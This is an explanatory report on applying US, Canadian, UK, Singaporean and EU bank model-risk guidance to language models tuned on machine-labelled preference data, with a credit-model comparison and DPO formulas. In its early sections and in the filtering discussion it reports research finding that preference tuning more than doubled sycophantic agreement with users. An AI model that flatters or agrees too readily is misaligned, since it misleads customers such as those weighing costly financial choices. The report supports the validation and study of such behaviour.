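# Validating language models trained on machine-generated preference data under bank model risk guidance

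## What bank model validation asks and what preference data is

Model validation in a bank assesses whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. Suppose a bank wants to offer its retail customers a chat assistant. It has built the assistant by adding its own instructions and product documents to a base model, a general-purpose language model licensed from a vendor. In a trial, a customer who is two payments behind on a credit card asks whether to withdraw retirement savings to catch up. The assistant answers warmly, declines to discuss investments and suggests calling the bank about a payment plan. The vendor trained the model on a large file of comparisons between answers, in most of which another language model had picked the better answer, and wrote no rules for any of this behavior. The bank's validator must now judge whether the assistant is fit for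 use.

The case is invented but not unusual. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, lists customer service among the uses of AI in the framework it gave its examiners in autumn 2026. Training on comparisons of this kind can also change what a customer would read. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in one version of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the training stage that used such comparisons.

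### How validators treat a credit model

Validators learned their trade on statistical models, and a credit default model is a typical one. It takes what the bank knows about an applicant (income, existing debts, past late payments), weights those inputs with a formula, and estimates the chance that the applicant will default within a year, say 2%. This fits the definition of a model in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011): a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies divide a model into inputs, processing and reports, and they expect validators to examine all three, whether the bank built the model or bought it.

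Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A credit model may be wrong because its developers left out something important or used bad records. It may also be accurate for its intended purpose but cause harm when used for another, such as when a bank uses a model estimated on salaried borrowers to price loans to business owners. The agencies add that risk accumulates across models that share data, assumptions or methods. A bank that builds six applications on one vendor's language model faces this problem in a form that the drafters of the 2011 guidance are unlikely to have foreseen.

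Validation has three core elements. One is **conceptual soundness**, which means that the developers can justify the model's design, assumptions and choice of data for its purpose. For the credit model, the validator reads the documentation and asks why the developers chose these variables over others, and whether the past loans in the data resemble the loans the bank makes now. If the developers used a stand-in for the applicant's income, such as the average income in the applicant's neighbourhood, they have to justify it. The validator also makes small changes to the inputs. If an extra $50 of monthly income halves the estimated chance of default, the model is probably unstable.

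**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's outputs with what happened or what was correct. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans, each with an estimated default probability of 2%. It should expect about 200 defaults, and if borrowers defaulted independently, the count would fall between roughly 173 and 227 about 95% of the time. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so a careful validator would allow a wider range. But 320 defaults in an ordinary year would be strong evidence that the model understates risk, or that conditions have changed since the developers estimated it. The validator can also check the model's ranking by testing whether borrowers who defaulted had worse scores than those who paid.

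The strictest version of this is back-testing, in which the validator compares forecasts with actual events from a period that the developers did not use. The period must match the forecast horizon, so a twelve-month default estimate takes at least twelve months to test properly. The agencies recommend using early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for back-testing. For loans, one such measure could be missed first payments.

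**Ongoing monitoring** means repeatedly checking that a model in use still performs as expected. Products and customers change, so a model that worked on last year's applicants may not work on this year's. Monitoring also covers overrides, where staff set the model's output aside. If loan officers keep reversing the credit model's decisions and turn out to be right, the agencies treat this as a sign that the model needs revision.

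The principle behind all three elements is **effective challenge**, the agencies' term for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An analyst who understands the credit model but whose bonus depends on loan volume does not provide it, and neither does an independent analyst whom the head of lending can ignore. Developers know their model best and validators should talk to them, but the agencies do not accept a developer as the only source for judging a model's quality. This standard is hard to meet for a bank that buys its language model from a vendor and gets most of its information about the model from that vendor.

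### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC issued guidance on model validation in May 2000, but practice stayed loose for years. At many major banks a handful of validators approved models, "sometimes without questioning what they were actually being used for", according to *US model risk rules put lions back in their cages*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance that went beyond validation to cover the whole life of a model, including its development, use and governance. When the OCC (2011) announced it, Mark Levonian, a senior deputy comptroller, said, "Model risk should be treated like other risks." The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with a cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and bankers came to call both by the letter's number, SR 11-7.

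The guidance had effects well beyond US banks, according to the Risk.net article. In June 2017, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance for the banks it supervises. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is unenforceable and excludes generative AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the 2011 vocabulary, including effective challenge and the three elements of validation. It defines model risk a little more narrowly, as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 text also counted damage to a bank's reputation. The agencies also concede that for some models a validator may learn more by measuring interpretability or benchmarking against other models than by evaluating the theory behind the design. This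 suits models whose workings nobody can write down as a short formula, and language models are an extreme case.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

Most vendors describe their training only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of training in unusual detail.

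Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 then went through two shorter rounds of the same kind of training, one weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge and the other towards long documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that, because prediction was its only objective, the model reproduces whatever patterns the text contained, including misinformation and abuse. Researchers usually call the model at this stage a "base model". The term can also mean the vendor's finished general-purpose model, which is the useful sense for a bank because that is the model it receives.

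In *supervised finetuning*, developers show the model instructions with good answers, and it learns to imitate those answers. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, meant for ordinary chat, learned from about 2.15 million prompts at this stage. The next stage is *preference tuning*, in which the model learns from comparisons instead of examples to copy. The last is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earned a high score. Developers can compute many of those scores mechanically, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. The order and number of these steps vary between developers.

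Preference tuning is a small part of training, and Olmo 3 Instruct used 259,922 prompts for it, but the model's behaviour changed considerably. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 42.2 before preference tuning to 69.7 after it, while the score on a set of safety tests fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The 7-billion-parameter version also improved greatly on chat, but its safety score barely changed, so the larger model's drop in safety may have more to do with that model than with the method. Preference tuning is still the stage to ask about for a validator who cares about tone and refusals.

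### What a preference pair is, and who labels it

Preference data consists of records stating which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. The most common form is the pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For the customer with the overdue card, one answer might explain the tax cost of an early withdrawal and mention the bank's hardship programme, while the other might encourage the withdrawal. A person or a model marks the first as chosen. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers like the first and less likely to give answers like the second. Some developers train a separate *reward model* to predict these choices and use its scores to train the language model, while others train the language model directly on the pairs.

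Developers collect comparisons because they are easier to get than perfect answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard method, in which annotators compare a model's responses instead of writing an ideal one. But each comparison contains very little information. It usually omits the reason for the choice, and often omits how much better the chosen response was.

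In **human-labelled** pairs, people choose the preferred answer. This is the original method, but the labels are imperfect. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the method's limitations, and the statistical literature treats human preference data as noisy. A contractor paid to compare a few hundred answers a day may not think of some things a bank's customers want from an answer.

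In **machine-labelled** pairs, the choice is made by a judge model, which is a language model that scores or ranks answers. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, picked the winner and the loser from the output of a pool of other models. Another 125,000 or so pairs had no judge. The developers took one answer from a large model and one from a very small model, and always marked the large model's answer as chosen. These labels reflect an assumption about model size, and no person or model had to compare the answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of language models, notes that models used as judges have already been through preference tuning, so whatever preferences they learned there can pass into the new labels.

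**Self-generated** pairs come from the model in training or an earlier version of it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers sample two answers from the model they are about to train, have the same model judge them, and train it on the result. Earlier studies found that a model learns better from pairs of its own answers than from pairs written by other models, which gives developers a practical reason to use them. Commercial developers use related methods. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models use a published statement of intended values to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can be used to train later versions of Claude.

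These categories describe only the labels. Even when people do the labelling, the answers usually come from a language model, so most preference data is partly machine-generated. For a validator, it matters more who or what decided which answer was better.

### The credit file beside the preference file

| | Credit default file | Preference file |
|---|---|---|
| One row contains | A borrower's details at application, and whether the borrower later defaulted | A prompt, two answers, and a mark on the better one |
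| Source of the label | An event in the borrower's account | A judgement by a person, a judge model or the model in training, or a rule of thumb |
| What another year adds | More defaults and repayments to compare with the estimates | Usually nothing about the pair |
| How to show a label is wrong | Look at the account history | For many pairs, only by asking another judge |

The credit file involves some judgement, because the bank decides what counts as default (ninety days late is a common rule). The bank also never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. But once it has fixed the rule, the account history shows whether each borrower defaulted, so two validators who disagree about a borrower can look it up.

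Some preference pairs have an answer the bank can check. If one response gives the right late fee and the other does not, the bank's own price list shows which is correct. The bank has no such reference for how sympathetic to sound, or for when to stop answering and refer the customer to a person. It might later see whether a customer with an overdue card caught up on payments, but only for the response that customer received, and a new job or a sick child could easily affect repayment more than anything the assistant wrote.

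A validator can check recorded preferences with a second judge. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *When Data is the Algorithm*, running an independent reward model over five openly published preference datasets, with labels from people in some cases and GPT-4 in others. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. It agreed more often in the fifth, which consists entirely of code, and the researchers suggest this is because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to spot.

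The reward model also learned from preference data, so either side could be mistaken when they disagree, and the 20–30% cannot be read as an error rate. There is some evidence that the datasets are flawed. When the researchers combined them and filtered out pairs that scored badly on several measures, the smaller mixture trained better models than any of the originals. But they tested the models mostly on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, where correct answers exist, so the result is little help in judging whether a warm reply to a customer in debt is the right one.

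In both 2011 and 2026, bank supervisors advised that when a model relies on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgement. This works for a loan officer's ratings, because borrowers eventually repay or default, but not for a file that records only judgements. For models that a bank cannot back-test, the 2011 guidance advised giving even more attention to the model's limitations and making sure senior management knows about them. A validator looking for those limitations in the preference data would first need to see the data, and Djuhera and colleagues report that most developers of leading models do not disclose theirs.

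## What bank supervisors say about language models

No US federal model risk guidance calls for validators to ask vendors for their preference data. The current guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI. The OCC has since discussed generative AI in a separate document, but that document is written for its examiners and sets no expectations for banks. Starting in May 2027, Canada's supervisor will ask for much more.

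### What SR 26-2 covers

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC keep the core of the 2011 definition of a model, a theory-based method that produces quantitative estimates, but add that the method must be "complex". They exclude simple arithmetic, such as in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The credit default model easily fits this definition, but it is less clear whether the chat assistant does. A language model computes a numerical probability for every possible next token, but the customer with the overdue card receives a paragraph of advice, which few people would call an estimate.

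The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 in a footnote that describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving." Agentic systems take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud.

The boundary is harder to apply in practice. Suppose a bank has a generative language model read loan officers' notes and rate each borrower's prospects from 1 to 10, then feeds that rating into its credit model. The credit model is in scope, and the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's inherent risk. A validator checking the quality of the ratings would end up examining the language model, which the guidance excludes. The agencies do not define generative AI in SR 26-2, and a definition would have helped with cases like this.

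The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business that community banks traditionally do not. But a $5 billion bank with a chat assistant and a few simple credit models is outside the guidance because of both its size and the technology it uses.

The same footnote says that, for tools the guidance does not cover, such as the assistant, a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose appropriate controls. So the bank has to decide how much to test the assistant and whether to call that testing validation. It can borrow methods from SR 26-2, some of which transfer well. For example, the agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but they accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to use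 the model before validating it. In that case they suggest limiting the model's use, monitoring it more closely and telling the people affected about its limitations. A bank that cannot see how a vendor trained its model could reasonably do the same, perhaps by not letting the assistant answer questions about debt until the bank has more evidence.

SR 26-2's ranking of models by materiality transfers less well to the assistant. Materiality depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. The assistant has no portfolio and satisfies no regulatory requirement, so a bank that applied these tests literally could call it immaterial. The agencies accept that a bank may do little more with immaterial models than identify them and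 watch for changes that would make them material. This seems like too little oversight for a system that might encourage someone to empty a retirement account.

### How much force it has

SR 26-2 has much less force than most readers would expect of a document from three bank regulators. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk.

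The exception matters for the assistant. An examiner could not criticise a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis. But suppose the bank never tested the assistant, and for three months it falsely told customers in arrears that the bank would waive their late fees. The examiner could then raise consumer protection law, which applies whatever technology the bank uses to talk to its customers, so it would be little help to the bank that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

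When the OCC issued the guidance, it rescinded the 2011 text along with its examiners' handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. A national bank looking for official instructions on validating a language model therefore has little earlier OCC material on model risk to use.

In April 2026 the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a public invitation to comment, on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Eight weeks later the trade news report *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) still described the request as a plan. In mid-September *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that generative AI remained outside the federal guidance. It is unclear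 whether the agencies have issued the request since then. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026), so any guidance that follows may be fairly light for simple uses.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing how banks use AI. The title is misleading because, in writing about AI risk, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Following an executive order of autumn 2026, the OCC uses the term for whatever US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of that technology. The term therefore covers even a modest fraud-scoring model. The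 OCC also discloses that it used AI tools to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

In a footnote, the OCC explains that the principles of SR 26-2 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic AI. The framework is therefore the closest thing to federal guidance on the assistant, at least for a national bank.

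The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), advises clients that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Most of what the firm reports from it is a list of things a bank "may" do. Still, banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind, as Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. A bank whose examiners have a document covering sixteen topics will want to be ready to discuss all of them.

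The OCC asks examiners to consider consequences before sophistication. For example, it suggests that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency it transfers to the system and how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including reversibility, customer impact, explainability and provenance.

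These tests suit the assistant better than the materiality test in SR 26-2 does. The assistant cannot move money, which lowers its risk. But customers read its answers before any employee does, and a customer who withdraws retirement savings on bad advice may not be able to undo the tax cost. An examiner who followed the OCC's factors would probably rate the assistant as much riskier than a drafting tool, even if both use the same base model.

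According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC says certain model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the potential consequences of the use, how quickly the system changes, its ability to answer the same question differently each time, and the bank's reliance on third parties. The three agencies had excluded generative AI from these principles in April, and in November the OCC alone offered them as optional advice. The text is consistent with validating either the assistant as customers use it or the underlying language model.

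### Whether the data provisions reach a vendor's preference data

A validator would look to the framework's data governance component for support in asking about preference data. According to Morrison Foerster, data governance may address the quality, lineage, representativeness, access, retention and use of data throughout the system's lifecycle. Lineage, much like provenance, is the record of where data came from and what happened to it. The bank may consider both the data it provides to the system and "new data created through prompts, outputs, embeddings, logs, feedback ...".

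"Feedback" and "synthetic generation" in the list seem to refer to data from a bank's own use of its assistant, although together they could fairly describe machine-generated preference data. Prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings (numerical versions of text that a system stores for searching) are also on the list, and all of them accumulate as a bank runs its assistant. In that context, feedback most naturally means the ratings that customers and staff give to the assistant's answers. Synthetic generation would cover things like the imaginary customer conversations that a bank has a model write for testing. The vendor's comparison file predates all of this data, and the bank has never held it.

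A wider reading has some support. A language model's lifecycle begins with its training, and a bank concerned with lineage might want to trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. The OCC also lists provenance among the factors for classifying a use, and suggests that a bank's inventory of AI systems might record it. An examiner could cite any of these points when asking about a vendor's training data.

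The narrower reading is still more likely. The provisions concern what a bank may do with data, and a bank can hardly set access rules or retention periods for an unseen file on a vendor's servers. The wording also comes from a law firm's summary, so individual words are weak evidence of what the provisions mean. Even the wider reading would not require anyone to produce the data, because everything here is something a bank "may" consider.

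These provisions clearly cover preference data that a bank makes itself. A bank might create such data through feedback, by passing customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the assistant's answers to the vendor, which uses them to tune a version of the model for that bank. It might also create the data synthetically, with its own developers generating pairs of answers about payment plans, having a judge model pick the better one in each pair, and finetuning the assistant on the result. A validator could then reasonably ask for the judge model's name and version, the instructions it received, and the number of pairs the developers discarded. The validator could also reasonably ask whether the data represents the bank's customers, since those who rate answers may differ from those who do not.

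The OCC's wording is most useful for the preference data that a bank already controls and least useful for the vendor's preference data, which did the most to shape the assistant. A bank that wants information about the vendor's data has to seek it through vendor management. SR 26-2 has a short passage on vendor products that mentions development data, but that passage does not apply to generative models.

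### What examiners have been asking

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and most of those banks also answer to a federal agency. On September 16, 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI Supervisory Framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape describes the framework as a set of questions, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners may use.

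PYMNTS reported that the state framework covers generative AI, so state examiners have guidance on it that SR 26-2 doesn't provide. The framework probably matters most for smaller banks, which the $30 billion threshold also generally excludes. By November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

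A bank that reports no use of AI may still have to show examiners its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). The bank may be mistaken, because a vendor's software update can add AI without the bank noticing, and staff sometimes use unapproved tools. Such a bank needs to find out which models it has before it can ask who labelled their preference data.

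Federal examiners have asked more detailed questions, though mostly about other topics. In June 2026, supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks whether AI systems could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits and whether the banks could shut the systems down, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the same governance and security standards as the bank. According to the report, the supervisors were asking only to better understand how banks use AI.

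By October, three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking about banks' use of more advanced models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Their questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether banks used AI agents in cyber defence and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The reporters relied on unnamed sources, and examiners surely asked other things too, so the reports are a guide to priorities and not a full list.

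None of the reported questions concerns how a vendor taught its model to behave. The one about Chinese technology comes closest because it concerns a model's origin, but it covers only the technology a bank uses, and a foreign model can also influence an American one through its training data. For example, an American research organisation built Olmo 3, but for the preference pairs made without a judge, both the large model that wrote the chosen answers and the small one that wrote the rejected answers were Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This need not be a problem, since a good answer about a late fee is good whichever model wrote it. But a bank that used Olmo 3 could truthfully report that it had deployed no Chinese model, so the examiner would not learn about the Qwen data from that question.

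### Canada, the UK, Singapore and the EU

Canada has taken almost the opposite approach to the US agencies. Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks, takes effect on May 1, 2027 and includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Canadian banks will therefore manage language models under the same guideline as credit models. OSFI expects banks to be able to trace the data behind a model to its source and to have controls on synthetic data.

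E-23's expectation about provenance applies to preference data more directly than anything in the American documents, because it covers all kinds of data. A preference label's provenance consists of the judge model and its version, the instructions the judge received, and any filtering the developer did afterwards. A Canadian validator can cite E-23 when asking for this information.

A bank may not get an answer, because OSFI supervises the bank and not the developer. The guideline may give the bank more leverage in contract negotiations, but it cannot force an American vendor to disclose its records. OSFI also lets institutions scale their effort to a model's risk, so a bank that rated its assistant as low-risk could presumably settle for less evidence about the data.

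In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, set out its model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so the assistant's paragraph of advice can count as a model output. However, the principles are general, and a validator would have to work out what good data means for a file of preferences.

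In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed separate guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines would cover generative AI and AI agents. MAS wants institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how material each use is, and apply controls over the whole life of a system, including its data and any third parties involved. The proposal covers topics similar to those in the OCC's framework, but MAS wrote it for institutions rather than for its examiners.

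The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by how they are used. A system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, so its provider must govern the training data, including where the data came from and how people or machines labelled it. These rules would suit preference data well, but a customer service assistant is not on the high-risk list. For such an assistant, a bank's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. Developers of general-purpose models have separate disclosure duties.

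### What "synthetic data" means in finance

OSFI's controls on synthetic data and the OCC's reference to synthetic generation are relevant to machine-generated preference data only if it counts as "synthetic data". In finance, the term usually means artificial customer records or transactions that resemble real ones. For example, a bank might generate artificial card payments, some of them fraudulent, so its developers can build a fraud model without handling real customers' accounts.

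The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and markets, convened a Synthetic Data Expert Group. In August 2025, the group published a report on governing synthetic data that firms generate and use for models. The report is a good guide to how the industry uses the term "synthetic data". The group focuses mostly on data that stands in for real records, and typically asks how closely the data matches the original, whether it is still useful for its task, and whether someone could use it to identify a real customer.

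Those questions are of limited help to a validator reviewing a preference pair. In the retirement savings example, a judge model marked the answer that explains the tax cost as the better of the two. That mark does not imitate anything, so there is no original to compare it with. There is little privacy risk if the customer is imaginary. Usefulness is worth checking, but a pair can be very useful for training a model to behave in a way the bank would not want. A preference file could pass all three checks and still teach the assistant to agree with customers too readily.

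Other parts of the usual governance for synthetic data apply better to machine-generated preference labels. A bank should know which system generated its data, for what purpose and under whose responsibility, and whether that system passed on its own biases. It makes sense to ask the same about a judge model. The term "synthetic data" can literally include preference labels, but people in finance have developed it, and most of the tests that go with it, for records that imitate real ones.

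The difference could easily matter, because one file may contain both. Suppose a Canadian bank finetunes its assistant on conversations with imaginary customers, and a judge model chooses between the answers. A validator who took "synthetic data" in its usual sense would check whether the imaginary customers resembled the bank's real ones, with plausible debts and incomes. They might never check how the judge chose between the answers, even though the assistant learns from those choices.

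## How language models generate and label their own preference data

A judge model's choice between two answers depends heavily on the prompts, the models that write the answers and the wording of the criteria, all of which developers choose beforehand. After the judge has labelled the answers, developers decide which labels to keep and how hard to train on them. A validator could ask for a record of each decision, mainly because random and repeated labelling mistakes have very different effects. Random mistakes mostly weaken what a model learns, but a judge that makes the same mistake in the same kind of case can teach the model the wrong behaviour there. Validators will not detect this problem from a good overall rate of agreement between the judge and people.

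### One pair from prompt to training

To build a preference pair about the customer who is two payments behind and asks about withdrawing retirement savings, a developer first needs a prompt, which can come from a real user, a paid writer or a language model. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues took about 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 42,000 from coding datasets and about 27,000 from safety datasets. Adding more coding prompts lowered the model's coding scores, so the topic of a prompt was a poor guide to its effect. A validator would want to know where the prompts came from and how many resemble the bank's own cases, since a file of 260,000 prompts might contain only a handful about missed payments.

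Next, one or more models write candidate answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness to make them differ. Some developers also make an answer bad on purpose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on models from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes giving a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt so that its answer doesn't address the original one. In the retirement case, that might produce a polished explanation of pension rules that ignores the overdue card. The validator needs a record of the model and version that wrote each answer, and of anything done to make an answer worse.

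The judge also needs written criteria, and their wording can greatly affect its judgments. Yuan and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for scoring answers out of five. One described five levels of quality and asked the judge to pick a level. The other added a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. The judge ordered answers as people had in 65.1% of pairs with the additive version, but in only 26.6% with the other. Guessing would get about half right, so tied scores probably explain some of the lower figure. A validator should ask for the exact wording, because a judge asked for the "most comprehensive" answer could easily choose a different one from a judge asked for the answer "most suitable for a customer in arrears".

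A judge's choice can also depend on which answer comes first. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that this position bias was worst in small judges, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Yuan and colleagues had their judge score each answer three times and took the average. A validator therefore needs to know not only the judge's name but also its version, the order of the answers and the number of times the judge was run, since each can change the result.

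The judge's output then becomes a label. In the method of Lee and colleagues, developers prompt the judge to choose answer 1 or answer 2 and record the probability it assigns to each. If it assigns 0.6 to answer 1, they can keep that number as a *soft label* or round it to 1, a *hard label*. Rounding makes a close call look the same as an obvious one, so a validator may want to ask whether the developer kept the probabilities.

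Few developers train on every pair. Yuan and colleagues discarded pairs with tied scores. Ettinger and colleagues removed irrelevant topics, chosen answers that mentioned other developers' models, and prompts that overlapped with their tests. They also noticed that chosen answers tended to be much longer than rejected ones, by about 538 tokens or more in a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. For ordinary chat and longer conversations, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

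Filters like these remove only what developers thought to look for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces sycophantic agreement to pairs with neutral content, which a topic filter would let through. A filter can also remove useful pairs. If good answers about hardship are usually long, a length limit might discard most of them. A validator would want each filter's rule and a count of the pairs it removed, by topic.

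Finally, the developer trains on the remaining pairs. For Olmo 3, scores on a chat benchmark and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so more data is not always better. Ettinger and colleagues trained versions with different amounts of data and different training settings, then chose among them partly with informal trials they call "vibe tests". Credit validators face the same problem when a developer estimates dozens of models and presents the best one. They would ask how many versions the developer trained and why it chose this one.

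### What training does with a label

Most preference training starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a quality score for each answer into the probability that one answer wins. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their training method on it. For two answers A and B to the same prompt x, the formula is:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, A)}}{e^{r(x, A)} + e^{r(x, B)}}$$

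The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The score r(x, A), usually called the reward, measures how good answer A is as a reply to x, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, as do scores of 1 and 0. The gap equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that A is preferred to the probability that it is not.

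The preference model should look familiar to a credit validator because it is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' scores. It assumes that a single score for each answer applies to everybody, which a validator could question. If half of a bank's customers want sympathy and the other half want a short factual reply, each answer wins 50% of the time and the model scores them as equally good, even though every customer prefers one of them.

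Developers who use a separate reward model fit it with this formula, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward without letting it drift too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip both steps. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model to minimise this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = \beta \left( \ln \frac{\pi(A_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i \mid x_i)} - \ln \frac{\pi(B_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(B_i \mid x_i)} \right)$$

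- L is the loss, averaged over the N pairs in the preference file.
- x_i is the prompt in pair number i, A_i is the chosen answer and B_i is the rejected one.
- π(A_i | x_i) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A_i after prompt x_i.
- π₀ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it was before preference tuning.
- m_i is the margin, which grows as training moves the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

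- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant. A higher β holds the model closer to the reference.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The derivation replaces each reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the logarithm of π/π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

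Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss for every pair is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Each training step gives the most weight to the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

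That is efficient when the labels are right. But if a label is wrong and the model ranks the pair correctly, the formula counts the correct ranking as an error and produces a large update toward the wrong order. The loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a model error, so somebody has to check the labels separately.

### Three early designs

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced an influential form of machine labelling in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a model to handle harmful requests well without any human labels about harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, and finetuned a model on the rewrites. The finetuned model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. This produced 182,831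 machine-labelled comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the mixture and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

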